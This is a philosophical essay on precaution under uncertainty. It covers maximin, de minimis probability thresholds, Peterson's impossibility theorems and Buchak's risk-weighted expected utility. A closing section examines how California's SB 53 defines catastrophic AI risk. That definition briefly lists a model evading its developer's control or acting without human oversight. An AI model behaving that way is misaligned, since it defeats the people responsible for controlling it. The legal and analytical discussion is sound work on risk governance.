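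Smith's example is weaker than it looks, because a moral objection could explain people's reaction to the draw. It is wrong to risk a stranger's life on a draw for some painkillers, whatever one thinks about normal and abnormal outcomes. That objection doesn't apply to the ordinary lottery, but the lottery only shows how people use the word "realistic". People might still make better decisions if they paid attention to probabilities instead.

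### Whether the filter is sensible

Ignoring a more probable harm in favour of a less probable one can lead to more deaths. Suppose two hazards could each kill a thousand people, and a government can afford to eliminate only one. Scientists understand the first hazard well and put its chance at 1 in 10 million. They don't understand the second, but unexplained incidents elsewhere suggest a chance of about 1 in 10,000. A government that considered only understood processes would eliminate the first and prevent an expected 0.0001 deaths. Eliminating the second would prevent an expected 0.1, a thousand times as many.

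Some filter on which outcomes count still seems necessary. In another of Smith's examples, a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if he doesn't get it. If the chance that he can and will do this is one in a billion, and the strike would kill five billion people, the expected number of deaths from keeping the wallet is five. A person who maximises expected utility must hand it over. If they think the probability is lower, the stranger could threaten something worse. A probability threshold avoids this result, and so does a requirement that people understand how the stranger would launch the missiles.

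The reason to prefer the requirement about processes is that baseless stories tend to come in opposing pairs. The phone masts might cause a fatal illness, but they might also protect people from one. If the evidence supports both stories equally and the effects would be equally large, the two cancel out and people lose nothing by ignoring both. An understood process, by contrast, gives people a reason to act in one direction. Worn brakes, for example, make a crash more likely and do nothing to prevent one.

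This is a good defence of the filter, but it depends on judging that one story is no more likely than its opposite. Where that judgment is false, as with the unexplained incidents, dismissing the harm is a mistake. Justifying the filter therefore requires comparing some probabilities, even though applying it does not.

### The jump at the cutoff

Using a probability threshold raises other difficulties, most obviously that a tiny difference in probability can reverse the decision. Suppose a regulator ignores any catastrophe less likely than 1 in 10,000 and applies maximin to the rest. A new solvent would bring a gain of 10 units but might cause a loss of 100,000. If the chance of the loss is 0.99 in 10,000, the regulator ignores it and permits the solvent. If the chance is 1.01 in 10,000, the regulator bans the solvent, although the expected loss has risen only from 9.9 to 10.1. The decision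 would then stay the same even if the chance rose to one in two and the expected loss to 50,000.

Hopster reports that Peterson and Roser have criticized precautionary principles for being too sensitive to the limit of what counts as realistic and insensitive to all other differences in probability. He calls this criticism misguided. He says that his principle is sensitive to every evidential probability, and that the limit reasonably separates evidence that justifies precautions from evidence that does not. The limit may be vague and contested, but there are clear cases on either side.

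A vague limit is not a serious problem in itself, since people manage with many vague distinctions. But the complaint is also about how much changes when an outcome crosses the limit. Hopster has a better answer in another part of his principle, which requires stronger measures for more plausible and more severe threats. A threat just above the limit might then justify only monitoring or research. Gardiner cannot give this answer, because maximin gives the worst outcome the same importance at every probability above the limit.

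In the solvent example, the jump does little harm. The break-even probability p* is 10/100,010, or almost exactly 1 in 10,000, so the regulator changes course at about the same probability as someone maximising expected utility. If the possible loss were larger or smaller and the limit stayed the same, the two would change course at different probabilities.

| Possible loss, for a gain of 10 | Break-even probability p* | Mistakes from a fixed limit of 0.01%, judged by expected utility |
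|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99% | Bans the solvent at chances between 0.01% and 0.99%, although the gain is worth the risk |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | Almost none |
| 100 million | 0.00001% | Permits the solvent at chances between 0.00001% and 0.01%, although the gain is not worth the risk |

The regulator could avoid these mistakes by lowering the limit for worse harms, but Carter and Peterson see a dilemma. If the standard of evidence is the same for all harms, a defender of precaution cannot explain why massive catastrophes deserve special treatment. If the standard is lower for worse harms, someone must decide who judges how bad they are. An environmental agency may regard the extinction of a species of Alaskan salmon as a grave loss, while a construction company may not. If the agency puts the loss at 100,000 and the company at 1,000, their break-even probabilities differ by a factor of about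 a hundred.

But any method that weighs costs against benefits has to settle how bad the extinction would be, so this is not a special problem for precaution. A more serious problem is that a limit that moves with p* makes maximin redundant. To set the limit, the regulator must compare the possible gain with the possible loss and then check whether the probability is high enough to make caution worthwhile, which is the calculation Harsanyi recommended in place of maximin.

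A threshold also gives no guidance when the precaution has dangers of its own that exceed the threshold. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* objects that a precautionary principle may then recommend both for and against the precaution, even with a de minimis condition. Maximin avoids that contradiction, but it cannot favour the option less likely to end in disaster, as with the dangers of rapid decarbonisation.

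### Dividing a catastrophe into scenarios

Whether an outcome is above a threshold may also depend on how someone describes it. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous leak, and the regulator ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 10,000. The regulator would consider the leak if it were described as a single outcome. But an engineer could list a hundred equally likely ways for it to happen, each involving a different valve. Each of these has a chance of only 1 in 100,000, so the regulator would ignore them all, even though the chance of a disastrous leak would still be 1 in 1,000.

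Smith gives a more everyday example. Someone wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting, and learns that one in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally dangerous. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, the person must consider the chance of releasing asbestos dust, but may ignore the chance of releasing blue dust and the chance of releasing brown dust, because each is 1 in 20,000. Expected utility avoids this problem because two chances of 1 in 20,000 add as much to the expected harm as one chance of 1 in 10,000.

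Describing the outcomes in as much detail as possible would leave the person with nothing to base a decision on. The drill could also release plaster, wood or concrete, in millions of different quantities and mixtures. If each of these counts as a separate outcome, every outcome is below the threshold, including the harmless ones.

A more promising solution is to group outcomes by how bad they are. The regulator would ask for the probability of any leak that bad, and the person with the drill would ask for the probability of any asbestos dust. This suits maximin, which already ranks outcomes from best to worst. But the chooser must then add up the probabilities of all the scenarios in a group, which is harder than judging them one at a time. Grouping can also readmit fanciful scenarios. A thousand unrelated stories about the end of civilisation, each with a chance of one in a million, add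 up to about 1 in 1,000. If the regulator applies the threshold to this total, the stories pass as a group, although none would pass alone.

Shue's account handles the division of the leak better. If the engineers understand how the plant could leak, they also understand how it could leak through a particular valve, so dividing the disaster into a hundred scenarios does not make any of them less realistic. Nor does collecting a thousand baseless stories give any of them a better basis. But people sometimes need to add risks up, because a harm that could happen in a thousand ways is more likely than one that could happen in only one of those ways. A filter applied to each process separately does not account for this. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson similarly object to Smith's theory, partly because risks "add up". Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that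 a reinterpretation of the theory can avoid their criticisms to an extent.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that a de minimis threshold has no place in a theory of how people should decide. They argue that it either requires people to ignore risks they should not ignore, including the sure death of a person, or is unusable for ordinary people with limited information and abilities. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, describe a choice between applying the principle locally and applying it globally.

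A probability threshold is difficult to apply whether risks are considered separately or added together. Suppose that pollution from a factory is certain to kill exactly one of a city's million residents, each equally likely to be the victim. If the factory's owners ignore any risk below 1 in 10,000 and consider the residents one at a time, they will ignore a death that is certain to happen, because each resident's risk is only one in a million. They could avoid this by adding up the risks first. But it would be arbitrary to stop at the residents of one city or the effects of one factory, and nobody knows all the small risks that their actions create or how these combine.

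Aven and Seif have defended the de minimis principle as a useful perspective for handling risk in practice. Ignoring small risks saves time, since an inspector who investigated every conceivable hazard would never finish a report. But if saving time is the justification, the threshold is a shortcut that people should abandon when they have reason to think it will mislead them. Smith, who is less sceptical than Lundgren and Stefánsson, thinks a theory of decision can leave open where the threshold is, and that judgments about particular cases can help people set it. He agrees that a threshold of probability faces serious problems, including the division of outcomes, and this is one of his reasons for preferring a threshold of abnormality. Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised three objections to that proposal too. Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*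 and outlines ways to modify the proposal.

### Combining a probability with confidence in it

A person who applies a threshold must also decide what to do with an estimate they do not trust. Carter and Peterson imagine an estimate that puts the chance of getting cancer from a substance at one in a billion, but has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. They think it would be ridiculous to ignore the substance, since the real probability could be much higher. But multiplying the two figures gives 1 in 100 billion, so the less anyone trusted the estimate, the safer the substance would seem.

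The alternative is to set separate limits for the probability and for confidence in it. Suppose that a regulator ignores a risk only if its estimated probability is below one in a million and the estimate has at least a 95 per cent chance of being correct. The regulator would ignore a risk just below one in a million if confidence in the estimate is 95.1 per cent, but not a risk of one in a trillion if confidence is 94.9 per cent. Carter and Peterson find this wrong too, because such a small difference in confidence should not outweigh such a large difference in probability. They add that stopping at probability and confidence seems arbitrary, since people can also be unsure how confident to be.

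Hopster thinks that multiplication is correct as long as the outcome stays the same and is the worst that could realistically happen. He gives the example of sea-level rise in the North Sea. If scientists first estimate that the sea will rise by at most 1 metre this century, doubts about the estimate are a reason to fear a larger rise. But if they have already taken these doubts into account and concluded that the rise will be at most 1 to 2 metres, nothing worse is realistic, so weaker evidence for this outcome makes it less likely to deserve precautions. Hopster thinks Carter and Peterson find the matter puzzling because they let the outcome vary.

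This does not fit their example. The outcome there is always cancer from the same substance, and doubts about the estimate are still a reason to worry. The real trouble is that multiplication leaves something out. It gives the probability that the estimate is correct and that cancer follows, but cancer could also follow if the estimate is wrong. If p is the estimate, c is the chance that it is correct, and r is the chance of harm if it is not, the overall probability is

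cp + (1 − c)r.

Suppose that r is 1 in 1,000, p is one in a billion and c is 1 per cent. The overall probability is then about 0.1 per cent, a million times the original estimate. If the original estimate were 10 per cent, the same lack of confidence would reduce the probability to about 0.2 per cent. Distrust moves the probability towards r, which raises it if the original estimate was below r and lowers it if the estimate was above r. Carter and Peterson have reassuringly low estimates in mind, while Hopster has alarmingly high ones in mind.

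The formula resolves the apparent conflict between their intuitions, but applying it requires a value for r, the chance of harm if the best available analysis is mistaken, and often nobody knows that value. If a person can say only that r is between one in a million and one in ten, most plausible thresholds fall within that range.

Hopster discusses a catastrophe with a probability between 0.001 and 10 per cent. He says some economists would use the most plausible figure in that range in their calculations, which he considers reckless when the outcome could be catastrophic. He would use the upper limit, because if the whole range is realistic on scientific grounds, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is the worst realistic case, and people should prepare for that.

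The choice of figure can decide whether someone takes the risk. If the possible gain is 1 and the possible loss is 99, p* is 1 per cent, so a person who follows Hopster plays safe. An economist who takes the midpoint of the range, about 5 per cent, does the same. But because the upper limit is ten thousand times the lower one, another economist might choose 0.1 per cent, which is a hundred times the lower limit and a hundredth of the upper, and so take the risk. Neither economist has evidence for one figure over the other, so Hopster is right to distrust such guesses.

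Hopster's own rule, which could mean preparing for a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, is close to the caution of the people in Ellsberg's problem who judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. It differs from maximin, which would consider the catastrophe and ignore the 10 per cent. The rule also makes people more cautious as the evidence gets worse, because poor evidence usually means a wider range of probabilities with a higher upper limit. For a scare that nobody has investigated, that limit might be very high. Hopster prevents this by requiring that the whole range be realistic on scientific grounds, but someone then has to decide which probabilities are realistic as well as which outcomes are.

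### The likelihood judgments that realism requires

The realism condition therefore requires different kinds of likelihood judgment on different accounts.

| What makes an outcome realistic | Likelihood judgment required |
|---|---|
| Its probability is above a fixed threshold | A number or a bound that places each outcome above or below the threshold |
| The evidence meets Hopster's minimum standard | A judgment about the quality of the evidence, and a rough upper bound when the probability is a range |
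| People understand the process and its preconditions are being met | A judgment about the quality of the evidence, and a ruling that outcomes without such support do not count |
| It would not be too abnormal, given the evidence | A ruling that very abnormal outcomes do not count, based on comparisons of normality rather than probability |

Only the first row requires a fixed probability threshold. The threshold argument is right that using the realism condition means excluding some conceivable outcomes, but a chooser can decide which to exclude by asking whether anyone understands how each would happen.

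Such a chooser has still not shown that the outcome is probable enough to justify giving anything up. The lottery win was realistic at one in ten million. If the possible gain is 1 and the possible loss is 999, p* is 1 in 1,000, and an outcome of an understood process may be much less likely than that. When the chance is known, as in a lottery, Gardiner's likelihood condition fails and the chooser should use that chance. When it is unknown, a chooser who plays safe must either judge that the chance is probably high enough to justify doing so or regard the loss as so bad that even a much smaller chance would be too high.

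## Whether calling an outcome unacceptable sets a probability threshold

Someone who cannot say how likely a catastrophe is might still refuse to risk it because it would be unacceptable. Rawls's condition that the rejected options have outcomes "one can hardly accept" seems to require a judgment of value and not of likelihood. But people also call risks unacceptable, and whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on how likely the bad outcome is.

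The word "unacceptable" can describe an outcome, as when a hospital manager calls it unacceptable for a patient to die from a transfusion of the wrong blood. It can also describe the chance of an outcome, as when an engineer calls a one-in-fifty chance of a bridge collapsing unacceptable. The engineer might still approve a bridge with a one-in-ten-million chance of collapsing.

The grave-risk condition makes more sense as a judgment about outcomes than as one about chances. If it were about chances, it would contain a probability threshold by definition, but it would be useless, because a chooser who could apply it would already know that the rejected option was too likely to end in disaster and would not need maximin. The difficulty with reading it as a judgment about outcomes is that people often choose options that have some chance of leading to an outcome they could hardly accept.

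### Driving, surgery and other ordinary risks

Most people regard their own death as about the worst thing that could happen to them. They still drive across town for dinner and have surgery under general anaesthetic for knee pain that isn't life-threatening. If asked why, they would say that the chance of dying is small, not that death is acceptable. A critic can infer that the possibility of an unacceptable outcome is never enough to rule out an option, and that any rule that excludes options on that basis alone must rely on an unstated probability.

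One reply is that people accept these risks only because every alternative also risks death. This is true of an operation on a burst appendix, since leaving it alone is more dangerous, but it is less convincing for the dinner. Suppose the chance of dying that evening is two in a million at home and three in a million for someone who drives to the restaurant. The diner goes out even though staying at home is safer. The risk of dying at home justifies that choice only if an extra one in a million is too little to matter, which is a judgment about likelihood.

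Another reply is that Gardiner's principle does not apply to these cases because the gains matter, so his small-gain condition fails. The patient wants to walk without pain, and the diner wants a pleasant evening. On this reply, calling an outcome "unacceptable" remains purely a judgment of value. But a dinner is a trivial gain compared with a life, and nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of death for it. The gain seems large enough to matter only because the chance of death is so small.

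Suppose that, for each person, death would be a loss of 1,000,000 units of utility, while the dinner is worth 2 units and a sound knee 10,000. The break-even probability p* is then about two in a million for the dinner and about 1 per cent for the operation. The highest chance of death that these people should accept differs by a factor of about 5,000, so if "unacceptable" does imply a probability threshold, that threshold is not fixed.

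A defender of Gardiner could also reply that maximin doesn't apply to driving, because good accident statistics mean that the likelihood condition fails. That reply doesn't cover a tourist who takes a taxi to a famous temple in a country that publishes no accident figures. She can't put a number on the risk, but it is still reasonable for her to go, because taxis are busy all day and she would surely have heard if one trip in a thousand killed the passenger. If a stranger offered to take her there in a home-made helicopter, she would have no such bound and would be sensible to refuse. Death is equally bad in both cases, so the difference must lie in what she can say about its likelihood.

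### Ranking catastrophe below everything else

A defender of choosing by the worst case can try to avoid judging likelihood by giving the avoidance of catastrophe absolute priority, so that no ordinary gain makes up for any chance of it. Daskal considered this kind of break in value on Rawls's behalf. The ranking depends only on value and sets no probability threshold. If one option cannot end in catastrophe and the others can, the chooser needs to know only that the catastrophe is possible.

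Such options are rare, however. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) discusses catastrophes that would cause human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. He notes that people cannot eliminate this risk completely. For instance, a change in the physical state of empty space might already be spreading towards Earth from a remote galaxy. Extinction is therefore the worst outcome of every option, so maximin recommends whatever would be best if extinction were about to happen. Bostrom concludes that, under maximin, everyone ought to "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", an implication he finds tempting but implausible.

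His conclusion assumes that nothing is worse than extinction. He notes elsewhere that some theories of value allow for states much worse than death, and on such a theory those states would be the worst case under maximin. Gardiner could also dismiss the remote galaxy as unrealistic. But Bostrom reports that people who have studied the total risk this century typically put it at 10 to 20 per cent, though he says their estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. If those estimates are even roughly right, no realistic option is free of the risk.

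Bostrom's own rule, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids such a catastrophe. Unlike maximin, this gives people a reason to make a catastrophe less likely even when they cannot rule it out. It also makes the likelihood of catastrophe the only thing that counts. As an absolute rule, it would favour a policy with a 1.999 per cent chance of catastrophe over one with a 2 per cent chance, even if the second would also end malaria.

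People who give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe need only compare its probability under each policy, not measure it, but even the comparison can be hard. If the chance of catastrophe is between 1 and 3 per cent under one policy and between 2 and 4 per cent under another, they may be unable to say which is safer. They must still decide that first, however small the difference, even if one of the policies would end malaria. If they weighed the other effects against the risk, they could choose that policy without knowing which was safer, provided the benefit was large enough.

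Bostrom avoids this by calling maxipok a rule of thumb and accepting that there are other moral ends. He supports the rule by calculating expected value. On a conservative estimate, Earth could support 10^16 future human lives, so reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives. By the same arithmetic, a policy certain to save a billion lives would be worth adopting if it raised the risk by less than one in ten million. Extinction is an enormous loss on this view, but people may still accept a small enough chance of it in exchange for something else.

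### Peterson's two impossibility results

Many defenders of precaution would give great weight to avoiding catastrophe but accept some risk of it for a sufficient benefit. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no precautionary principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. By a "fatal" outcome he means any outcome worse than some cut-off, which may be vague. He proved two impossibility theorems, each showing that a precautionary rule conflicts with other conditions that a good decision rule should meet.

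PPα, the rule in Peterson's first theorem, requires the chooser to prefer the option less likely to have a fatal outcome, and to be indifferent if both are equally likely to have one. This rule conflicts with a condition he calls covariance, that an option gets better when a worse outcome becomes less likely and a better one correspondingly more likely. The invented example of two drugs below shows how.

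| Drug | 97% of patients | 2% of patients | 1% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Recover | Die quickly | Die slowly in pain |
| Y | Recover | Die slowly in pain | Die quickly |

Each drug has a 3 per cent chance of killing the patient, so PPα requires the chooser to be indifferent between them. But a painful death is less likely and a quick death more likely with drug X than with drug Y, so covariance requires the chooser to prefer X. No one can satisfy both requirements.

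A defender of precaution can avoid this result with a small concession, by dropping the requirement to be indifferent between options that are equally likely to be fatal. A cautious person can still consider how bad the deaths would be. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025), who proves a more general version of the theorem, concedes that an advocate of precaution might appeal to other considerations in such cases.

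The second theorem's conclusion is harder to avoid. Under its rule, PPδ, the chooser should prefer the option less likely to have a fatal outcome only when the possible fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson thought the rule so weak that no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject it.

PPδ conflicts with what Peterson calls the Archimedean condition. Under this condition, if an option gets worse because a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for the loss. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the condition with figures adapted from Steel.

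| Option | Gain of 10 | Gain of 5 | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Modified | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Take the loss of 10 to be the fatal outcome. The conflict then arises in three steps.

1. The modified option has a smaller chance of the best outcome and a smaller chance of the fatal one. The two changes balance exactly, so the options are equally good.
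2. The modified option is ten percentage points less likely to be fatal. If this is a large enough difference, PPδ requires the chooser to prefer it.
3. The chooser cannot prefer one of two options that are equally good.

Peterson's theorem also assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, and that an option is never worse than another if its outcomes are at least as good as the other's in every circumstance. Boyer-Kassem suggests that PPδ and the Archimedean condition conflict even without these assumptions.

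Accepting only increases in risk that are too small for PPδ to forbid does not avoid the conflict. Suppose PPδ forbids an increase of one percentage point but not an increase of a tenth of a point. A society with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe accepts an extra tenth of a point for better hospitals, then another for cheaper energy, and so on until the chance is 2 per cent. If each step leaves things at least as good as before, transitivity implies that the last situation is at least as good as the first, but PPδ requires the society to prefer the first.

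Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a general result of this kind using a further technical condition. He requires only that the benefit at least makes up for the extra risk, not that the two balance exactly. This answers an objection from Steel, who pointed out that people cannot say what would balance exactly if they can only sort outcomes into classes such as "good" and "catastrophic". They can still be sure that some benefits are large enough.

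### Deep uncertainty and values that cannot be compared

Boyer-Kassem objects that precaution matters most where Peterson's assumptions fail. Peterson assumes that people can compare the value of any two options, while many advocates of precaution think that a fatal outcome and an ordinary benefit have no common measure. Peterson suggested a way to extend his theorem to such cases. In a reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections and doubted that the extension could work.

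Stewart shows that the notion of acceptability has a purpose. He assumes only that a person faced with some options will find at least one of them acceptable. An acceptable option need not be at least as good as every other. Suppose someone ranks medicine above teaching and teaching above music for usefulness, and reverses the order for self-expression. She may find both medicine and music acceptable without being able to compare them, and reject teaching because it comes first in neither ranking.

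He treats likelihood in the same permissive way. A person may have a set of probability assignments, and judge one event at least as likely as another only if every assignment in the set agrees. If the assignments disagree, the person need not rank the two events. In the extreme case, the set contains every possible assignment.

Stewart also replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one. It requires only one pair of options that have the same possible outcomes, where exactly one outcome is fatal and none is negligibly unlikely. One of the options must be sufficiently more likely than the other to be fatal, but still acceptable. PPδ, restated in terms of acceptability, makes that option unacceptable, so the two conditions contradict each other. The proof takes only a few lines because the weakened condition is almost a direct denial of PPδ. The argument's force therefore depends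 on whether such a pair exists. An invented example, surgery for a patient with a crippling illness, seems to provide one.

| Treatment | Death | Lifelong pain | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Operation | 3% | 7% | 90% |

Surely the patient may choose the operation. A defender of PPδ could say that two percentage points are not a sufficient difference, but would then have to name a difference that is sufficient and insist that no patient may accept it, however bad the pain. Saying that death and pain have no common measure doesn't help either, because the example requires only that the operation be acceptable.

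### What a defender can give up

The most direct response is to deny that any such trade is acceptable. Boyer-Kassem argues that the distinction between fatal and other outcomes was meant to rule out these trades, and that no advocate of precaution had ever proposed the Archimedean condition. A person who gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe is therefore consistent, but must reject the operation, which is a major drawback. Stefánsson finds this view too implausible to deserve serious discussion. In 2018, he observed that most people supported research on artificial intelligence because of benefits such as safer roads and more accurate diagnoses, even when they knew that scholars had warned of catastrophe.

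A defender can instead accept the trades and let people ignore any chance of catastrophe below some fixed level. Stefánsson shows that this version of the principle satisfies transitivity but has the same problem as the factory owners' reasoning, which considered each resident's risk separately. If the level is 1 per cent, a planner will approve five policies that each carry a separate 0.3 per cent chance of catastrophe, although together they carry about 1.5 per cent. The planner could avoid this only by evaluating together every policy they will ever consider.

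One could also restrict precaution to cases where people cannot compare likelihoods at all. Stefánsson grants that his results do not apply there, but he thinks people are almost never that ignorant. Boyer-Kassem makes a related point about surprises, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, and some writers think precaution matters most when nobody can make one. This does limit the theorem, but it does not help a follower of maximin, who also needs a list.

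Gardiner's better answer is that he never accepted PPδ. His principle does not apply to the patient, because the patient cares a great deal about recovering. Maximin does not imply PPδ either, because it does not favor whichever of two options is less likely to end in the same catastrophe. So Peterson's theorems do not refute the use of maximin under Gardiner's conditions. They are a problem for people who try to improve on maximin by comparing chances of catastrophe while still accepting trades.

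Stewart suggests that such people apply the two kinds of reasoning in turn. They first discard any option that does not maximise expected utility on at least one of the probabilities they consider possible. From the rest, they choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Suppose a risky option could gain 1 unit of utility or lose 99 compared with a safe option, and the chance of the loss is between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The risky option is best at 0.1 per cent and the safe one at 10 per cent, so both pass the first stage. At 10 per cent, the risky option's expected utility is 9 units lower, so they choose the safe one. But if the whole range were below p*, which is 1 per cent here, the first stage would eliminate the safe option, however terrible the possible loss sounded.

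Stewart credits Paul Bartha and his co-authors with a rule that reverses the order, so that the chooser first avoids catastrophe and then maximises expected utility. That rule gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority and has the same drawbacks. Stewart's order avoids these drawbacks, but it requires the chooser to have at least a range of probabilities. If the range excludes no probabilities, comparing the options' lowest expected utilities leads to the same choice as maximin.

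### Caution when the probabilities are known

On Rawls's and Gardiner's accounts, one of the conditions for using maximin would no longer be met if scientists established the precise probability of a catastrophe. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that risk-avoidance, which does not depend on missing probabilities, supports precaution better than ambiguity aversion does.

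Buchak sets out the theory of risk behind this argument in her work on climate change. Suppose that an option's possible utilities, from worst to best, are u1, u2 and u3. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

u1 + r(probability of at least u2) × (u2 − u1) + r(probability of u3) × (u3 − u2).

The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. The cautious person in the election example squared the probabilities, so for that person r(x) = x².

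In Harsanyi's example of the two jobs, with death worth 0, the poor job 99 and the good job 100, the break-even chance of death was 1 per cent. With r(x) = x², flying to Chicago is worth 100(1 − p)², where p is the chance of a fatal crash. This equals 99 when 1 − p is the square root of 0.99, so the break-even chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. The table below gives the break-even chances for other values of the poor job and for a much more cautious person, whose r(x) is x¹⁰.

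| Value of the poor job | Break-even chance, expected utility | Break-even chance, r(x) = x² | Break-even chance, r(x) = x¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 29% | 7% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Greater caution lowers the break-even chance, but only maximin lowers it to zero, because under maximin r is zero at every probability below one. If the chance of a crash is one in ten million and the poor job is worth 99, a person would turn down Chicago only if r(x) were about x to the power of 100,000. Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ widely in their attitudes to risk, but that some attitudes are unreasonable. In one of her examples, a person values success as a musician ten times as much as success as a lawyer, and has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding in music. Buchak thinks choosing law would be overcautious.

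On this account, a person can call death the worst outcome, give it extra weight and still take an ordinary flight, without setting a threshold below which they ignore the risk. The account also explains why caution matters more in some decisions than in others. Buchak compares a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing with one that pays $4 either way. A risk-avoidant person might take the $4 if there is only one toss. But over a long series, the $10-or-nothing toss is almost certain to pay close to $5 on average, so nearly everyone should prefer it. A catastrophe that would end the series does not average out in this way.

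Many policies impose risks on people whose attitudes to risk nobody knows. Buchak thinks policymakers should then assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. For climate change, she concludes that people should accept very costly limits on their activities even if the chance of disaster is fairly small.

### Probabilities that Rawls's parties lack

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to Buchak's use of her formula to choose principles of justice, because the formula needs probabilities that Rawls's parties do not have. Buchak assumes, as Harsanyi did, that each party has an equal chance of being anyone. But to work out the chance of being rich or poor, the parties must also know how many people would be rich or poor under each set of principles.

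Suppose that in one society 60 per cent of people are in an upper class with a utility of 30, 20 per cent are in a middle class with 20, and 20 per cent are in a lower class with 10. The average utility is 24. With r(x) = x², the risk-weighted value is 10 + (0.8² × 10) + (0.6² × 10), or 20. A risk-avoidant party would therefore prefer a society in which everyone has 21, while Harsanyi would prefer the unequal one. If the parties do not know the sizes of the classes, they cannot do either calculation. They can still follow maximin, which compares only the lowest utility in each society, 10 and 21.

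Weithman doubts that anyone could know the size of each class in advance. A society that maximised average utility would need firefighters and teachers, for example, and the pay required to attract them would depend on how much people valued leisure and envied each other. Buchak had asked what would follow if people did discover laws of behaviour that fixed these sizes. She saw no reason to hide the sizes from the parties, since knowing them would not tempt the parties to favour themselves, and the parties' decision rule could ignore them if they turned out not to matter morally. Weithman answers that any such laws would depend on a society's technology, culture and resources. He argues that the original position can yield fundamental principles of justice only if it expresses moral ideals more demanding than impartiality, and that these ideals exclude such information.

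This is a serious objection to replacing Rawls's argument with Buchak's, but it matters less outside the original position, where nobody has a moral reason to hide the evidence. An official deciding whether to license a chemical may lack exact probabilities, but usually has some idea of the range. Suppose the chance of disaster is between 0.2 and 2 per cent, and licensing the chemical would bring a gain of 1 without a disaster and a loss of 99 with one. The official cannot decide by expected utility, because the break-even chance is 1 per cent, which is inside the range. With the risk function r(x) = x², the break-even chance is about 0.5 per cent, which is also inside it. But with r(x) = x¹⁰ it is about 0.1 per cent, which is below the whole range, so the official should refuse the licence. A more risk-avoidant chooser can therefore justify caution with less information about likelihood,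 but still needs some evidence that the chance is not too small.

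## How laws, company frameworks and researchers decide which AI catastrophes count

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so anyone who wants to prevent one has to decide which possible catastrophes are credible enough to plan for. Gardiner's criterion was that they be "realistic". Legislators and companies have since used other terms, such as "foreseeable", "material" and "plausible", some of which now have legal force.

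### A scale of harm without a scale of likelihood

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and requires their largest developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

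The Act therefore gives a number for the harm but not for the likelihood, and its definitions do not cover "foreseeable" or "material". "Foreseeable" is most naturally read as a judgment about the quality of the evidence, because it depends on what a competent developer could have anticipated. "Material" is closer to a judgment that the risk is probable enough to count, but the Act does not specify how probable that is. If a developer thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that its model will help somebody kill 60 people, a lawyer could reasonably call the risk immaterial, yet call the same chance material if there might be 60 million victims. On that reading, the probability needed for a risk to count falls as the possible loss grows, so whoever applies the test is already weighing likelihood against harm, as Harsanyi would.

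Because the definition requires a single incident, it excludes harm spread across many smaller ones. If a model helped a thousand criminals kill ten people each in unconnected attacks, 10,000 people would die and none of the attacks would meet the definition.

California leaves much of the decision to the companies. A large developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". One developer might plan for anything likelier than 1 in 1,000 and another for anything likelier than one in a million, and nothing in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk settles which is right. The Act also requires a state department to review some of its definitions every year, including that of a frontier model, but not that of catastrophic risk.

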